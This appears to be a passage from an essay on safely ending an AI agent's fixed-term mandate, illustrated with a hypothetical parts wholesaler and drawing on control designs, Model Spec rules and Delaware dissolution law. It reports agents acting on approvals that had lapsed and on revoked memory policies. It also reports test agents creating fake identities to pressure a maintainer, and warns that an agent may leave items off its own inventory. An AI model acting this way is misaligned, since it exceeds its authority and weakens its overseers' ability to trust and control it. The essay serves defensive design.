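In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) groups lost skill with other things that remain in an institution after it withdraws an AI system. The paper is mainly about failed systems, but Frimpong notes that successful ones leave debris too. The table lists Frimpong's six kinds of debris, with invented examples from the wholesaler.

| Kind of debris | What remains | Example at the wholesaler |
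|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Outsiders' distrust of the institution | Buyers doubt all its advice after the mistake about bearing life |
| Accountability | Repairs that are nobody's responsibility | Nobody has the job of correcting the old advice |
| Capability | Lost human skill | Nobody can set a reorder level by hand |
| Data | Records that contain the system's judgements | The paper mill's file still lists flexible payment terms |
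| Procedural | Routines that assume the system's output | Staff wait for a priority score that no longer arrives |
| Equity | Unrepaired harm to particular people | A small supplier is still off the approved list because of a wrong score |

Frimpong's stronger case is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authority used an algorithm to flag benefit claims as possibly fraudulent, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry found that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families. Many had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and in more than 1,600 cases youth services took children from their homes. The government resigned in January 2021. Later that year, fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation.

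Turning off the algorithm did not cancel those families' debts or return their children. But officials demanded repayment under harsh rules that Parliament had passed, so much of the damage would be hard to blame on software alone.

The evidence from Amazon is much thinner, as Frimpong acknowledges. Between 2014 and 2017 the company developed a tool that rated job applicants from one to five stars. It learned from ten years of hiring decisions that had mostly favoured men, and it marked down applications containing the word "women's". Amazon later abandoned the tool. Frimpong suggests that recruiters may have kept some of its habits, but no public account shows whether they did. Frimpong takes the lack of an account as a sign that organisations record little after a withdrawal, but it is equally consistent with recruiters never having paid the tool much attention.

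Frimpong proposes a protocol of 13 steps for withdrawing a system:

- Steps 0 to 3 set the conditions for withdrawal, preserve the system's outputs and decision logs, document what people used it for, and review incidents and near misses.
- Steps 4 to 7 look for altered data, leftover routines, lost skill, distrust and exclusion.
- Steps 8 to 12 give affected people a way to seek redress, name an officer responsible for the remaining risk, carry out repairs, inform the public and record the lessons.

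Each step of the protocol lists the evidence an auditor should be able to see. For lost skill, this includes staff interviews and an assessment of training gaps. At the wholesaler, an interviewer would soon find that nobody can explain the reorder rules. The protocol would be less useful for the storage bucket, because none of its steps requires anyone to check which outside systems still call the withdrawn system.

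Nobody has yet tested the protocol on a real withdrawal, and Frimpong doubts that organisations would adopt it voluntarily, because it asks them to document their own failures and name someone responsible. A company that did so honestly would give its critics the kind of evidence that its competitors could keep private. Frimpong therefore wants regulators or large customers to require the protocol, with some legal protection for honest disclosure, as aviation has for incident reports.

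### Exit plans and the European model

The protocol begins when an organisation decides to withdraw a system, which is too late to keep the old software or the clerks. An exit plan begins earlier, and the European Union has required one from banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025 under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA).

Under Article 28, a firm that uses outside technology services to support critical or important functions must be able to leave the provider without disrupting its business, breaking other rules or giving its clients a worse service. It must identify alternatives and plan how to move the service and its data to another provider or back in-house. It must also document the plan, test it sufficiently and review it periodically. Article 30 requires the contract to include a transition period during which the provider keeps the service running.

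DORA does not apply to a wholesaler of machine parts, but the company could copy it on a small scale. It would keep the old ordering software installed, at $500 a month. A clerk would run a week's orders through it once a quarter, at $2,000 a run. The agent would write out its reorder rules in plain language with a set of tests, and a clerk would check them, for another $10,000. The plan would cost $24,000 over the year.

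In return, the switching cost in month thirteen might be $40,000 instead of $110,000, mostly because the old software is still there and the rules are on paper. If the wholesaler leaves, it saves $70,000. If it stays, the most the provider can charge falls from about $6,556 a month to about $4,611, so the plan may pay for itself even if nobody uses it. Such a plan would be poor value for a minor tool that the company could replace in an afternoon, which is a good reason for DORA to limit the duty to important functions.

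An untested plan is worth much less than a tested one. In the first test week, the clerk might discover that the old software can't read the scanners' new labels, a problem that is much easier to fix in month four than in month thirteen. Tests can also cause trouble, since a clerk who is out of practice may order the wrong parts.

The transition period is awkward for an agent with a fixed term because it keeps the agent working after its mandate was supposed to end. The wholesaler could limit the agent to answering questions for 60 days, with no power to place orders or change code. The agent's advice should be optional, like a former chief executive's.

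The replacement named in an exit plan may be less independent than it looks. If it runs on the same AI model as the current agent, one fault or price rise could affect both. If hundreds of firms name the same provider in their plans, it may not have room for them if they all switch at once. Exit plans also do little about users' attachment to a particular agent, or about a supplier whom the reorder rules have treated unfairly.

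An exit plan also protects only the company that makes it. Suppose one of the forty buyers has built its stock system around the nightly price list. That buyer has no contract with the agent's provider and no right to a transition period. The wholesaler could move back to its old software without losing an order, and the buyer might learn about the change only when the price list stopped arriving.

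## Limits set before the term ends

The wholesaler could only make a good exit plan while its old software and its clerks were still there. An agent can likewise prepare from the start to end whatever it builds. In 2016 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky called this an abortable plan. In his example, an AI asked to paint a car pink makes tiny machines that copy themselves and do the painting. The AI's off switch stops the AI, but the machines may carry on. In an abortable plan, the AI designs the machines so that a single instruction, given at any moment, makes them and all their copies destroy themselves.

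An off switch stops an agent but not the processes it has started, which need a separate abort instruction. A company can add an off switch after the agent is built, but an abort instruction works only if those processes can receive it. When the wholesaler's agent stopped, its three subagents kept collecting quotes. If the agent had used a service that stops when instructed and passes the instruction on to any further subagents, a clerk could have ended all the work with one message.

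Yudkowsky wanted the half-finished plan and the abort together to change the world as little as possible. The wholesaler would want a narrower abort that ends the quotes and the scheduled jobs but leaves the stock on the shelves.

Abort instructions don't work on reputation or knowledge. The painting machines obey them because the AI built them to, but the agent didn't build its forty buyers or the suppliers who read its price file, and no message can make them forget. The agent can limit this influence earlier, when it decides whether to send the file.

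### What expiry saves

Unlike an abort instruction, which someone must remember to give, an end date takes effect automatically, so it can also save people from searching for leftovers afterwards.

Suppose the agent sets up 400 small arrangements during the year, such as permissions, scheduled jobs and standing orders, and the wholesaler wants to keep 60 of them. If each one expires unless someone renews it, setting the expiry dates costs $2 each, or $800, and renewing the 60 costs $25 each in staff time, or $1,500. The wholesaler also loses $500 on each of three arrangements that it needed but let lapse by mistake, or $1,500. The total is $3,800.

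Without end dates, the wholesaler pays $12,000 for a search in month thirteen. The search misses 10% of the 340 unwanted arrangements, and those 34 cost $200 each, or $6,800, bringing the total cost to $18,800. Expiry is much cheaper unless mistaken lapses are expensive. In this example, the two methods cost the same if each mistaken lapse costs $5,500.

The wholesaler avoids searching for leftover arrangements only if every arrangement has an end date. If the agent can create a scheduled job without one, the wholesaler still has to look for such jobs. The system that runs the jobs should therefore refuse any job without an end date, whatever the agent intended.

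End dates also work better for some kinds of influence than for others:

| What the agent sets up | What an end date can do | What remains anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Subagents and scheduled jobs | End their permissions | Accepted work that needs no further permission |
| Contracts | End the obligation, if the other side agrees | Deliveries and payments already due |
| A subsidiary | Require it to close on a set date | Its lease and debts |
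| Blockchain code | Stop the program after a date, if the agent includes this before publishing it | The whole program, if the agent didn't |
| Reputation | End the agent's use of the name "Parts Desk" | The buyers' trust |
| Information | Close access to a shared file | Whatever people have read or copied |
| The ordering system | Switch it off | The need for it |

The claim that nobody has to search later for a gain that was set to expire is therefore strongest for permissions. It fails for trust and for information that someone already has.

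Expiry can make the problem of dependencies worse. If the ordering system stopped on the last day of the term, the wholesaler couldn't order parts, because the clerks who once did that work have gone. Names shouldn't expire automatically either, because a fraudster could then claim the name of the agent's storage bucket.

### Permissions that need a heartbeat

A fixed end date leaves a permission open until that date, even if the agent stops months earlier. One solution is to make permissions lapse unless the agent keeps showing that it is running. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (2026) describes such a design, Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials. An agent that has passed permissions to subagents must regularly send a heartbeat, which is proof that it is still running. When the heartbeats stop, the subagents lose their permissions, and so does anything below them.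 This limits the "zombie window", the time during which a subagent can still act after its parent has stopped.

Suppose the wholesaler's agent sends a heartbeat every ten minutes, and each subagent's permission expires fifteen minutes after the latest heartbeat. If the agent stops at noon, the permissions lapse by about 12:15, even if nobody knows the subagents exist. The limit holds only if the computers' clocks roughly agree and nobody else has the key that signs the heartbeats. If the agent left a copy of that key with a subagent, the subagent could keep renewing its own permission.

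Short permissions make ordinary faults more disruptive. If the agent's server goes down for an hour at night, all three subagents stop, including one that was halfway through comparing quotes. Longer permissions would let them keep working through the crash, but would also let them run for longer after a real shutdown.

Under Liu and colleagues' rule, the subagent that also works for the toolmaker should keep running as long as the toolmaker's heartbeats continue.

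A heartbeat has no effect on accepted work that no longer checks for permission. Such work still needs something like Zhu and Wang's quiescence protocol.

### Permissions that end with a subtask

The wholesaler can also tie a permission to a piece of work. *Lingering Authority* tests a system called PORTICO that does this for coding agents. In the task of copying a timeout setting from one file to another, it works as follows:

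1. A written task contract lists what the agent may use from the start, what it may request later, what event ends each later permission, and what is always forbidden.
2. The agent requests the second file. PORTICO checks the request against the contract and issues a handle, a temporary reference that works only for that file and that part of the task.
3. When the tests pass, PORTICO cancels the handle and removes it from the options the agent sees.
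4. If the agent tries the old handle again, PORTICO refuses before anything changes. The agent can't get the permission back by arguing for it. A new one requires a fresh event from a trusted source, such as a person's approval.

The researcher compared PORTICO with a system that gave the same permissions at the same moments but never withdrew them. Both completed the tasks equally well. After the subtask ended, PORTICO rejected all 10 attempts to reuse an old permission, while the other system allowed all 10. In a separate test of six forbidden writes to files, PORTICO blocked all six and the other system allowed them all.

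These were small, controlled tests that deliberately included the reuse, so they don't measure how often an agent would try it in ordinary work. They do show that an agent can lose a permission early without getting worse at its job. Hiding options the agent can't use may also reduce how often it tries them, since the number of blocked proposals rose from 67 to 84 when the agent could see a wider range of actions under the same checks.

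In the wholesaler's case, the agent could have access to the sales figures only during one negotiation in month four. It then could not have sent them to other suppliers in month eight, unless it still had them in its notes. PORTICO withdraws access to a file but leaves what the agent has already read in its working memory. The supplier in the month-four negotiation would also keep its copy.

### Checking approval when the effect happens

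A manager may approve an action that the agent carries out hours later, when the approval no longer fits. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, examined 17 public security advisories about faults in three agent products. The makers have since fixed all 17 faults. In 12 cases, the approval had never covered what the agent did. In the other five, the approval had stayed in force after something it depended on had changed, for instance when someone had rewritten the approved script.

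Santos-Grueiro proposes that the service that makes an action final should check the approval in that same operation. The approval must still be live and match the exact action. The facts behind it must still be true, any earlier steps it depends on must be complete, and the action must arrive by a permitted route.

A single approval has to meet all these conditions. Suppose a manager approves an order for 500 seals under price list 7. List 8 then raises the price, and the manager approves the order again but later withdraws the second approval. If a system checks separately for a live approval and for one that names the current price list, it will find both, because the manager never withdrew the first approval and the second names list 8. But no live approval covers the order at the new price.

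Santos-Grueiro then gave five AI models 18 tasks in which the facts behind an approval could change, and the instructions stated the rule. When nothing alerted them to the change, all five usually completed the task with an unauthorised effect, even when they could have found the change by checking. Prompt notices prevented nearly all such effects for the GPT, Fable and Sonnet models but fewer for Qwen and Gemma. The count for Fable covers only the requests its provider answered.

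The check worked without relying on the model to be careful. In one set of tasks, agents fixed faults in a program and tried to publish the result after losing permission to do so. A service that checked only the program's state let all 12 forbidden changes through, while one that checked the approval let none through. In 11 of the 12 cases where the agent got no warning, the agent published to a test system instead after being refused, as its instructions allowed. In another test, the check refused 28 writes that would otherwise have gone through. A better-behaved model could not have prevented those writes, because the model had no chance to act between losing permission and the write.

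The check added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds. Setting it up is the larger burden, because someone has to list every fact that matters and route every protected action through the check. Santos-Grueiro's guarantee also does not cover information the agent has already disclosed.

None of this would have stopped the bearings contract. At the end of month nine, the agent had valid signing rights, and it signed the contract it meant to sign. Even a perfect check would have approved the contract because the mandate didn't limit how long a commitment could last.

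### Human approval beyond the term

The mandate could require a person to approve anything that outlasts the term. The test would use the last date on which a commitment can still cost the company something, including any automatic renewal. For the bearings contract, that date is the end of month 69, or month 129 if it renews once.

Taken literally, the rule would cover too many purchases near the end of the term. Few purchases made in month two would extend past month twelve, but almost all of those made in the last weeks would, because even an ordinary order may allow 30 days for payment. The wholesaler might exempt orders that end within 60 days after the term ends and cost less than $5,000. It would then have to add up orders from the same supplier, or the agent could split a large commitment into many small ones.

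The rule should also cover disclosures and exclusive deals, or the agent may trade sales data for the discount instead. It should cover subagents too, since a contract signed by a subagent binds the wholesaler just as much.

Approval works only if the person understands what they are approving. Suppose the agent asks the head of purchasing to approve "a supply agreement that saves $90,000 this year". That is true but omits the $456,000 the contract could cost later. A standard form should show the end date, the cost of leaving and what the company gives up, in figures that someone other than the agent has checked. In month nine nobody may know about the cheaper manufacturer, so even a careful reader could still approve the deal.

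Too many approval requests can lead people to stop checking them. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how OpenAI wants its models to behave, warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions may train them to confirm everything. The head of purchasing will probably give some thought to three requests a month, but will soon approve forty a day without reading them.

The wholesaler also has to tell its suppliers about the rule, or the agent's apparent authority may still bind the company.

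### A register kept as the work proceeds

The agent should keep a running register of what it creates, promises, delegates and discloses. An agent that knows in month nine why it chose a supplier and what it offered in return may have lost track by month twelve, as the shop manager Luna did with its own attendance policy.

Suppose the approval rule had been in force and the head of purchasing had agreed to the bearings contract on condition that it included a break clause. The entry might look like this:

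| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and date | 214, last day of month nine |
| Commitment | Buy all bearings from one manufacturer for five years |
| Reason | Guaranteed supply, and a $90,000 discount in months ten to twelve |
| Last date of effect | End of month 69, or month 129 if renewed once |
| Ways out | Break clause at the end of month 33, for $90,000; objection to renewal by the end of month 63 |
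| Control | The wholesaler; the agent has no further power over it |
| Information disclosed | Expected monthly volumes |
| Others who rely on it | The manufacturer, which plans to hire a second shift |
| Approved by | Head of purchasing |
| Responsible after the term | Head of purchasing |

The last field may save the most money, because it gives a named person the job of meeting the renewal deadline.

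Other entries would need different fields. For a subagent, the register should list the service that runs it, the permission it uses and how to stop it. For information, it should list the recipients, any promise of secrecy and the source of figures such as the 8,000 hours.

An agent can forget to make an entry or decide that something is too minor to record. The wholesaler can reduce this problem by requiring the entry before the action can go through. Its signing service would reject a contract without an entry number, and its mail system would hold a price file until the agent had recorded the recipient. These checks cover only what passes through the company's own systems.

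The register also can't contain what the agent never learned. The agent could record that it introduced the pump maker to the bearings manufacturer, but not that the two later began to trade without the wholesaler. And a complete register is sensitive, because a supplier that obtained it would know when each of the wholesaler's contracts ends and how much the wholesaler would pay to leave.

### What developers ask of their models

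A wholesaler may hope that the agent's developer has already trained it to follow rules like these. Some of them appear in OpenAI's published intentions. OpenAI added principles for agents to the Model Spec in September 2025, according to its *Model Release Notes*. The October 2025 edition required an agent and its user to agree on a scope of autonomy, covering the agent's goals, its acceptable side effects and when it must ask. It suggested recording the scope with fields for permitted tools, maximum cost and latest time.

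That edition also stated that "every scope must include a shutdown timer". When the timer ran out, the agent had to stop acting until someone confirmed a new scope. It needed explicit authorisation to start subagents or acquire resources. If it delegated work, it had to ensure that subagents and outside parties stayed within the same scope and obeyed requests to stop.

These rules would have helped with the three subagents. The timer, though, limits when the agent acts, and the bearings contract needs no further action from it. A separate principle comes closer to covering surviving influence. It required agents to minimise bad surprises, defined as "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" that the user might not have meant to allow. The exclusivity clause fits that description fairly well. The same edition barred models from accumulating computing power, data, credentials or other resources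 as a goal of their own, but it didn't mention contracts or the trust of other people.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI published a new edition of its Model Spec, organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the earlier text in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. Under a new section, models should actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and make their actions easy to follow. Models also should not get around a restriction by delegating the forbidden work.

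But OpenAI moved the principle on controlling side effects from the "root" level, which nobody can override, to the "user" level, which a user can override with an explicit instruction. Mowshowitz regrets the change, but reports an assessment from the AI model Claude Opus that it made no practical difference, given what users could already do. At the wholesaler, a manager in a hurry could now tell the agent to ignore side effects, including those on suppliers and buyers who had no say in the decision.

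Anthropic has published a similar document, which it calls a constitution, for its Claude models. According to Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, it includes a rule to avoid drastic, catastrophic or irreversible actions. A contract with a break clause is none of these, so an agent could sign dozens of such contracts and still follow the rule.

These documents describe how the companies want their models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that the company's models don't yet fully match the spec, which usually describes behavior OpenAI is aiming for up to three months ahead. Training can lag behind a change to the rules or accidentally teach the opposite. A model may also behave well in training for reasons that make it behave badly in a new situation.

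*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) reports how often OpenAI's models complied with its Model Spec in 596 short test conversations, graded by another AI model. Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. The public tests covered only text conversations, and OpenAI measured agents' behaviour internally, so these scores provide no direct evidence on whether an agent would respect a deadline or stop its subagents. Chan found a similar gap in OpenAI's safety report for the coding model GPT-5.3 Codex, whose tests didn't clearly check whether the model paused for approval when it should.

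Santos-Grueiro's five-model study is more relevant to the wholesaler because it measured what agents did after an approval changed. The models had the rule in their instructions but still mostly broke it when nothing alerted them. A written rule seems worth having, but the wholesaler should also put the check in its own systems.

### What short commitments cost

If every commitment had ended with the agent's term, the wholesaler would have been protected from the bearings contract, but it would also have lost the discount and the guaranteed supply. Other long commitments are worth making.

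Suppose a supplier of custom housings could buy a $240,000 machine that makes the wholesaler's parts $6,000 a month cheaper. The machine would save only $54,000 in the nine months left in the term, so the supplier won't buy it. A five-year contract would save $360,000, leaving the two companies $120,000 to share. A strict limit would prevent that gain, and the loss wouldn't appear in the accounts. A break clause that makes the wholesaler repay the unrecovered cost of the machine could protect both sides, but the supplier has to trust that the wholesaler can pay.

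Short limits also reduce trust. In month eleven, one of the forty buyers asks for a twelve-month guarantee on a large batch. An agent that can't make promises beyond the term can offer only a few weeks, and the buyer may go elsewhere. The wholesaler could offer the guarantee itself after a person approves it, but that takes longer, and some buyers won't wait.

Hiring raises the same problem as dealing with suppliers. Few good candidates would leave a secure job to direct the subsidiary if the post had to end with the agent's term. The wholesaler might have to pay more for a temporary director or accept someone less experienced.

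A sensible default is therefore that the agent's arrangements expire with the term unless a person decides otherwise. The wholesaler would approve the housings contract, insist on a way out of the bearings contract and let the quote subagents expire. It would sometimes choose badly, but someone still working there in month thirteen could explain why the company agreed.

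## Carrying out the wind-down and checking it

Some of the agent's arrangements will outlast its term whatever the default, and somebody at the wholesaler has to deal with them. Company law has long covered a similar job, because a company that closes also leaves behind leases, unfinished contracts and sometimes injuries that nobody has noticed yet. Delaware, where many large American companies register, has detailed rules for this.

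### How a Delaware company closes

Under section 278 of the Delaware Code's *Sale of Assets, Dissolution and Winding Up*, a dissolved company continues to exist for three years, or longer if the Court of Chancery, the state's business court, allows it. During that time it can bring and defend lawsuits, sell its property, pay its debts and give what is left to its stockholders, but it can't carry on its old business.

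The same rule covers companies with a fixed term. A company's founding document can set an end date, and the company then dissolves on that date even if nobody files the paperwork. The three years for closing begin on that date.

A company can close in two ways. The longer one involves the court:

1. The company writes to everyone it knows has a claim and publishes a notice in newspapers. The notice sets a deadline for claims, at least 60 days away.
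2. It accepts or rejects each claim within 90 days of receiving it. A person whose claim it rejects has 120 days to sue.
3. It offers security, such as money in a separate account, to people whose contracts may entitle them to payment later.
4. It asks the court how much to set aside for claims that nobody has made yet, but that known facts make likely within five years. The court can extend this to ten years and can appoint someone to represent the future claimants at the company's expense.
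5. It pays the accepted claims, sets the security aside and distributes the rest.

Anyone who received the notice and missed the deadline loses the claim.

On the shorter route, the company draws up its own plan to pay known claims and provide for those likely to arise within ten years. According to Richards, Layton & Finger (2020), a Delaware law firm, this route involves no notice to creditors, deadline for claims or court approval, and most other states' laws resemble it. It takes less work but gives less protection, and Fox Rothschild's *Dissolution and Winding Up of a Delaware Corporation Part II* warns that it exposes directors and stockholders to potential liability over what the company paid its creditors.

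### Where an agent differs from a company

Each of these steps has a rough equivalent for an agent:

| What the company does | What the wholesaler could do | Where the comparison fails |
|---|---|---|
| Stops business, then takes up to three years to close | Bars the agent from new work, then allows 90 days to close | A closing company keeps its property, but the agent has given back its keys, so someone else has to act |
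| Notifies claimants and sets a deadline | Writes to suppliers, buyers and the quote service | The wholesaler can't cancel a late claim just by setting a deadline |
| Offers security for payments that may fall due | Budgets for rent, deposits and the cost of leaving contracts | The agent has no money of its own |
| Provides for claims nobody has made yet | Sets money aside for damage from wrong advice | Money can't make a supplier forget a price |
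| Gives what is left to stockholders | Takes over records, names and working systems | Nobody can hand over the buyers' trust in the agent itself |

The biggest difference is that the wholesaler stays in business, while a dissolved company disappears. Creditors of a closing company accept a deadline because its money has to be shared out eventually. The wholesaler's buyers have no such reason to accept one, so a letter to them can help gather information but can't limit what they may claim.

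Unlike a dissolved company, an agent can also carry on elsewhere. The same AI model can be working for a competitor the next week, perhaps with the same name and the same notes about the forty buyers. And a creditor can sue a closing company's directors if they hide assets, but nobody can sue the agent.

Delaware law is also mainly about money. If a closing factory leaves its town with fewer jobs and a worse road, the company owes nothing unless somebody has a legal claim. Most of what the wholesaler's agent left behind, such as the suppliers' knowledge of its prices, gives nobody a claim either. The part worth copying is the separate closing period, in which someone may finish old business but not start anything new.

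### The order of the steps

Doing the right things in the wrong order can cause damage. For example, in month six the agent might have sensibly scheduled a job that orders three months of stock if the agent fails to check in for 48 hours, so that the shelves stay full during a breakdown. If the wholesaler switches the agent off on a Friday evening without knowing about the job, the job spends $300,000 on Sunday. Such a job is the reverse of the heartbeat design, in which permissions lapse when the signal stops.

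*Safe AI Evaluation* describes an orderly shutdown procedure that deals with this kind of trigger in tests of AI systems. With some additions, the procedure would suit the wholesaler too. The work should start about 30 days before the term ends, while the agent can still answer questions.

1. **Stop new work.** The wholesaler's systems refuse new contracts, subagents and scheduled jobs from the agent. Ordinary stock orders continue under a spending limit. Without this step, the list in step 2 would be out of date before anyone finished it.
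2. **List what remains.** The register is the starting point, and someone compares it with payments, messages and server logs. The wholesaler also makes a copy of the agent's memory that the agent can't change. Nobody deletes anything yet, because a deleted note may be the only explanation of a job that turns up later.
3. **Disable what would start when the agent stops.** This covers the emergency stock order, along with saved instructions and settings that could restart old work.
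4. **Put a replacement in charge of whatever must continue.** Someone else has to be running the ordering system before the agent stops. A week of working side by side would show whether the replacement can cope.
5. **Stop the agent, then settle each item on the list.** The wholesaler ends it, transfers it to a named person, discloses it to the people affected, or knowingly leaves it alone.

If an agent is doing serious harm, the wholesaler should stop it at once and search afterwards for what is still running. Acting this quickly may mean the wholesaler has to accept an unwanted stock order.

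"Knowingly leave" might look like an excuse for doing nothing. It differs from neglect because somebody has to write down the item, the reason for leaving it and the date on which to look at it again. At the wholesaler, the finished list might look like this:

| What remains | Choice | What someone does | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bearings contract | Transfer | The head of purchasing takes it over and tries to cut the commitment to 70% | A signed change, or a reminder set for the month 63 deadline |
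| Subsidiary | Transfer, then end | The wholesaler instructs the director and settles the lease | The landlord's written release |
| Nine scheduled jobs | End six, transfer three | A clerk becomes responsible for the three that reorder stock | No run of the other six for 35 days, long enough to catch a monthly job |
| Three subagents | End | The quote service closes the order, and the shared subagent goes on working for the toolmaker | The service's own records; if it has none, the item stays open |
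| "Parts Desk" | Transfer and disclose | Forty buyers get a letter saying who now answers | Replies, and a call to the ten largest |
| Price file | Disclose or leave | Suppliers known to have used it get a request for confidentiality; the rest get no letter | A dated note of the decision for each supplier |
| The 8,000-hour figure | Disclose | Eleven buyers get the corrected figure | Eleven confirmations |
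| Ordering system | Transfer | A contractor runs it, using a set of tests | The tests pass with the agent switched off |
| Storage bucket | Leave for a year | It holds a notice of the new address | Logs of who still uses it |
| Pump maker's direct orders | Leave | Nothing | Nothing to check |

The pump maker is on the list although nobody will do anything about it. Without that entry, a new manager who noticed the lost sales in month fifteen might spend weeks looking for a fault in the ordering system.

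### Who should do the closing

The agent knows most about what it left behind. It could explain in a minute why one supplier gets paid on the ninth of each month, while an outsider might need a day to find out. Asking the agent also adds little expense, since it is already running. But it may leave things out, by oversight or because keeping them in place would serve its goal. *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) reports that in July 2026, agents that the UK AI Security Institute was testing created fake online identities to pressure a software maintainer. A principal therefore has good reason to check an agent's own list of what it set up.

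Delaware company law allows either insiders or outsiders to wind down a company. Under section 279, the Court of Chancery can make a dissolved company's directors trustees of its affairs, or appoint other people as receivers. Any creditor, stockholder or director can ask for this, as can anyone else who shows good cause. If the company is insolvent, the Delaware Code lets the trustee or receiver question witnesses under oath and decide which claims to allow. A claimant who disagrees has 30 days to appeal.

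An independent closer for an agent would need similar access to the mailbox, the bank statements and the suppliers. The closer can compare the agent's answers with the records, but an oath would add nothing because the agent has no fear of a perjury charge. The closer doesn't have to be as clever as the agent. *Safe AI Evaluation* points out that checking one specific condition can be much easier than doing the original task. For example, a clerk who can't follow the reorder rules can still tell from the log whether a job ran last night, but only if the agent can't edit the log.

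The wholesaler can also use the two separate lists to estimate how many items both missed, with a method biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the agent lists 50 items, and the closer, who hasn't seen that list, finds 40. Of those 40, 32 (80%) are also on the agent's list. If the agent found 80% of all items, the true total is 50/0.8, or about 62. The two lists together contain 50 + 40 − 32 = 58 items, so about four are missing from both.

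The estimate assumes that an item the agent left out is no harder for the closer to find than any other. If the agent left out items that appear in no log, both lists will miss them and the estimate will be too low. A low overlap is still a useful warning. If the closer's 40 items had included only 15 of the agent's 50, the estimate would be about 133 items, and the wholesaler should keep looking.

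A closer has weaknesses too. One who charges by the hour gains from a long list, and one who doesn't know the trade may cancel a standing order that keeps a hospital's pumps running. If the closer is an AI system built on the same model as the agent, it may overlook the same things. The best arrangement is probably for the agent to write the first list and answer questions, the closer to search separately and decide what is missing, and the wholesaler's managers to choose what happens to each item.

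### Lee's four kinds of closure

Once the list is finished, someone still has to prove that the decisions on it were carried out. Zhu and Wang describe a proposal for doing this, Moon Lee's *From Revocation to Closure*, a technical note published by the RISU Institute in 2026. Lee groups the evidence under authority, execution, commitments and operational state. Someone first declares what will count as closed in a given case, and a verifier then compares the evidence with that declaration.

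For the wholesaler, the four categories might come down to these questions:

- *Authority.* Can anything still act with a permission that came from the agent's mandate? The evidence would include a test in which an old credential fails.
- *Execution.* Is any work still running, or waiting in a queue? Here the wholesaler depends on what the quote service can show.
- *Commitments.* What has the agent promised, and who is responsible for each promise now? The bearings contract could count as closed once the head of purchasing has signed for it, even with years left to run.
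- *Operational state.* Which rules, settings and saved instructions from the agent are still in use, and has anyone reviewed them?

Keeping the categories separate prevents a good result in one from hiding a problem in another. The wholesaler may find that authority is closed and every commitment has an owner, while execution remains indeterminate because it can't confirm that the quote service has stopped. Zhu and Wang's certificate covers only part of this, so the wholesaler could have a perfect certificate and still have no one in charge of the bearings contract.

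Lee's verifier can only check evidence, not shut anything down. Someone else has to collect the evidence and choose the standard it must meet. A weak standard, such as "a commitment is closed when it appears on a list", would be easy to meet, but meeting it would show very little. The buyers' trust and the suppliers' knowledge also seem to fall outside all four categories, since neither is a permission, a running process, a promise or a setting.

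Checking a wind-down should involve testing whether what the agent gave up still has any effect, because a label marking it as revoked can be wrong. In *Revoked but Still Authoritative*, Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) tested five agent memory systems that keep outdated facts and mark them as invalid. They loaded each system with a revoked policy and its replacement, then checked which one it retrieved and what the agent did with it. They used nine policy scenarios and nine AI models. None of the five systems enforced the revocation by default. The revoked policy could rank above its replacement, and agents acted on it.

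The software may still retrieve the clerk's old note about the paper mill before the dated correction. Shen and colleagues built a guard that sits between the agent and its memory and withholds revoked records. A wholesaler without such a guard should check what the software retrieves when somebody asks about the mill, because an "invalid" mark beside the old note is very weak evidence that it no longer comes up.

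### What public documents describe

Developers publish much more about what their agents can do than about how to reverse what the agents have done. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) reviewed 63 public documents on AI agents. Of these, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They rated each document's description of certain functions as clear, partial or unclear.

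Forty documents clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 clearly described records of its actions. Only two clearly described a way to recover from an action or roll it back. Another 38 described recovery partly, for instance by mentioning a snapshot of the files without explaining what would happen to a message the agent had already sent. Retrying the same task did not count as recovery. Only four documents clearly described a checker independent of the agent. Only one described a way for an affected person to challenge what an agent had done, and it concerned AI systems in general.

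These numbers don't show how many agents lack a way to recover. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents with plenty of technical detail, one person did the main coding, and a company may have controls it doesn't publish. Many of the research papers were about something else, such as how well an agent completes a task. But a wholesaler choosing an agent can read only what is public. It will usually learn which systems the agent can change, but seldom what the provider would do if a change turned out to be wrong.

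Shi and DiFranzo also explain why a good log isn't enough. A buyer whose order the agent cancelled may never find out that an agent was involved, and so won't know whom to ask. If the closing letter to each buyer gave a reference number and the name of someone who can reopen a decision, the buyer could use the wholesaler's records without having to see them.

### Claims that arrive years later

Some consequences appear only after a closing seems finished. In the Delaware Supreme Court case *Anderson v. Krafft Murphy* (2013), people brought asbestos-related claims against a company more than ten years after it had dissolved, when its only remaining assets were insurance policies. The court held that Delaware's dissolution rules set no general time limit for such claims. The National Law Review explains that the short deadlines for claimants didn't apply because the company had never sent these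 people notice of its dissolution or rejected their claims. But the company's three years for winding down had long ended, so it could no longer act for itself, and a receiver had to defend the lawsuits.

The wholesaler's nearest equivalent is the machine builder that printed the 8,000-hour figure in a manual for 200 customers. Suppose one customer in ten would run the bearing until it failed, at a cost of $6,000 each. Without a correction, the expected damage is 200 × 0.1 × $6,000 = $120,000. If the builder passes on the correction and it reaches 160 customers, only 40 remain at risk, and the expected damage falls to $24,000. The wholesaler can set aside that amount in case it turns out to be liable.

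In year four, the wholesaler will need the agent's messages to the builder and someone who can find them, which is another reason not to wipe everything on the last day. It won't need a receiver, because the wholesaler still exists.

Whoever does the closing may also worry about liability. An opinion published by Delaware Courts describes an earlier case in which a company handed its closing to a separate trust. The trust could not rely on the three-year rule to block later claims because it was a different legal entity. Directors who follow the statutory steps, by contrast, are not personally liable to the company's claimants. Stockholders may have to return money, but never more than they received.

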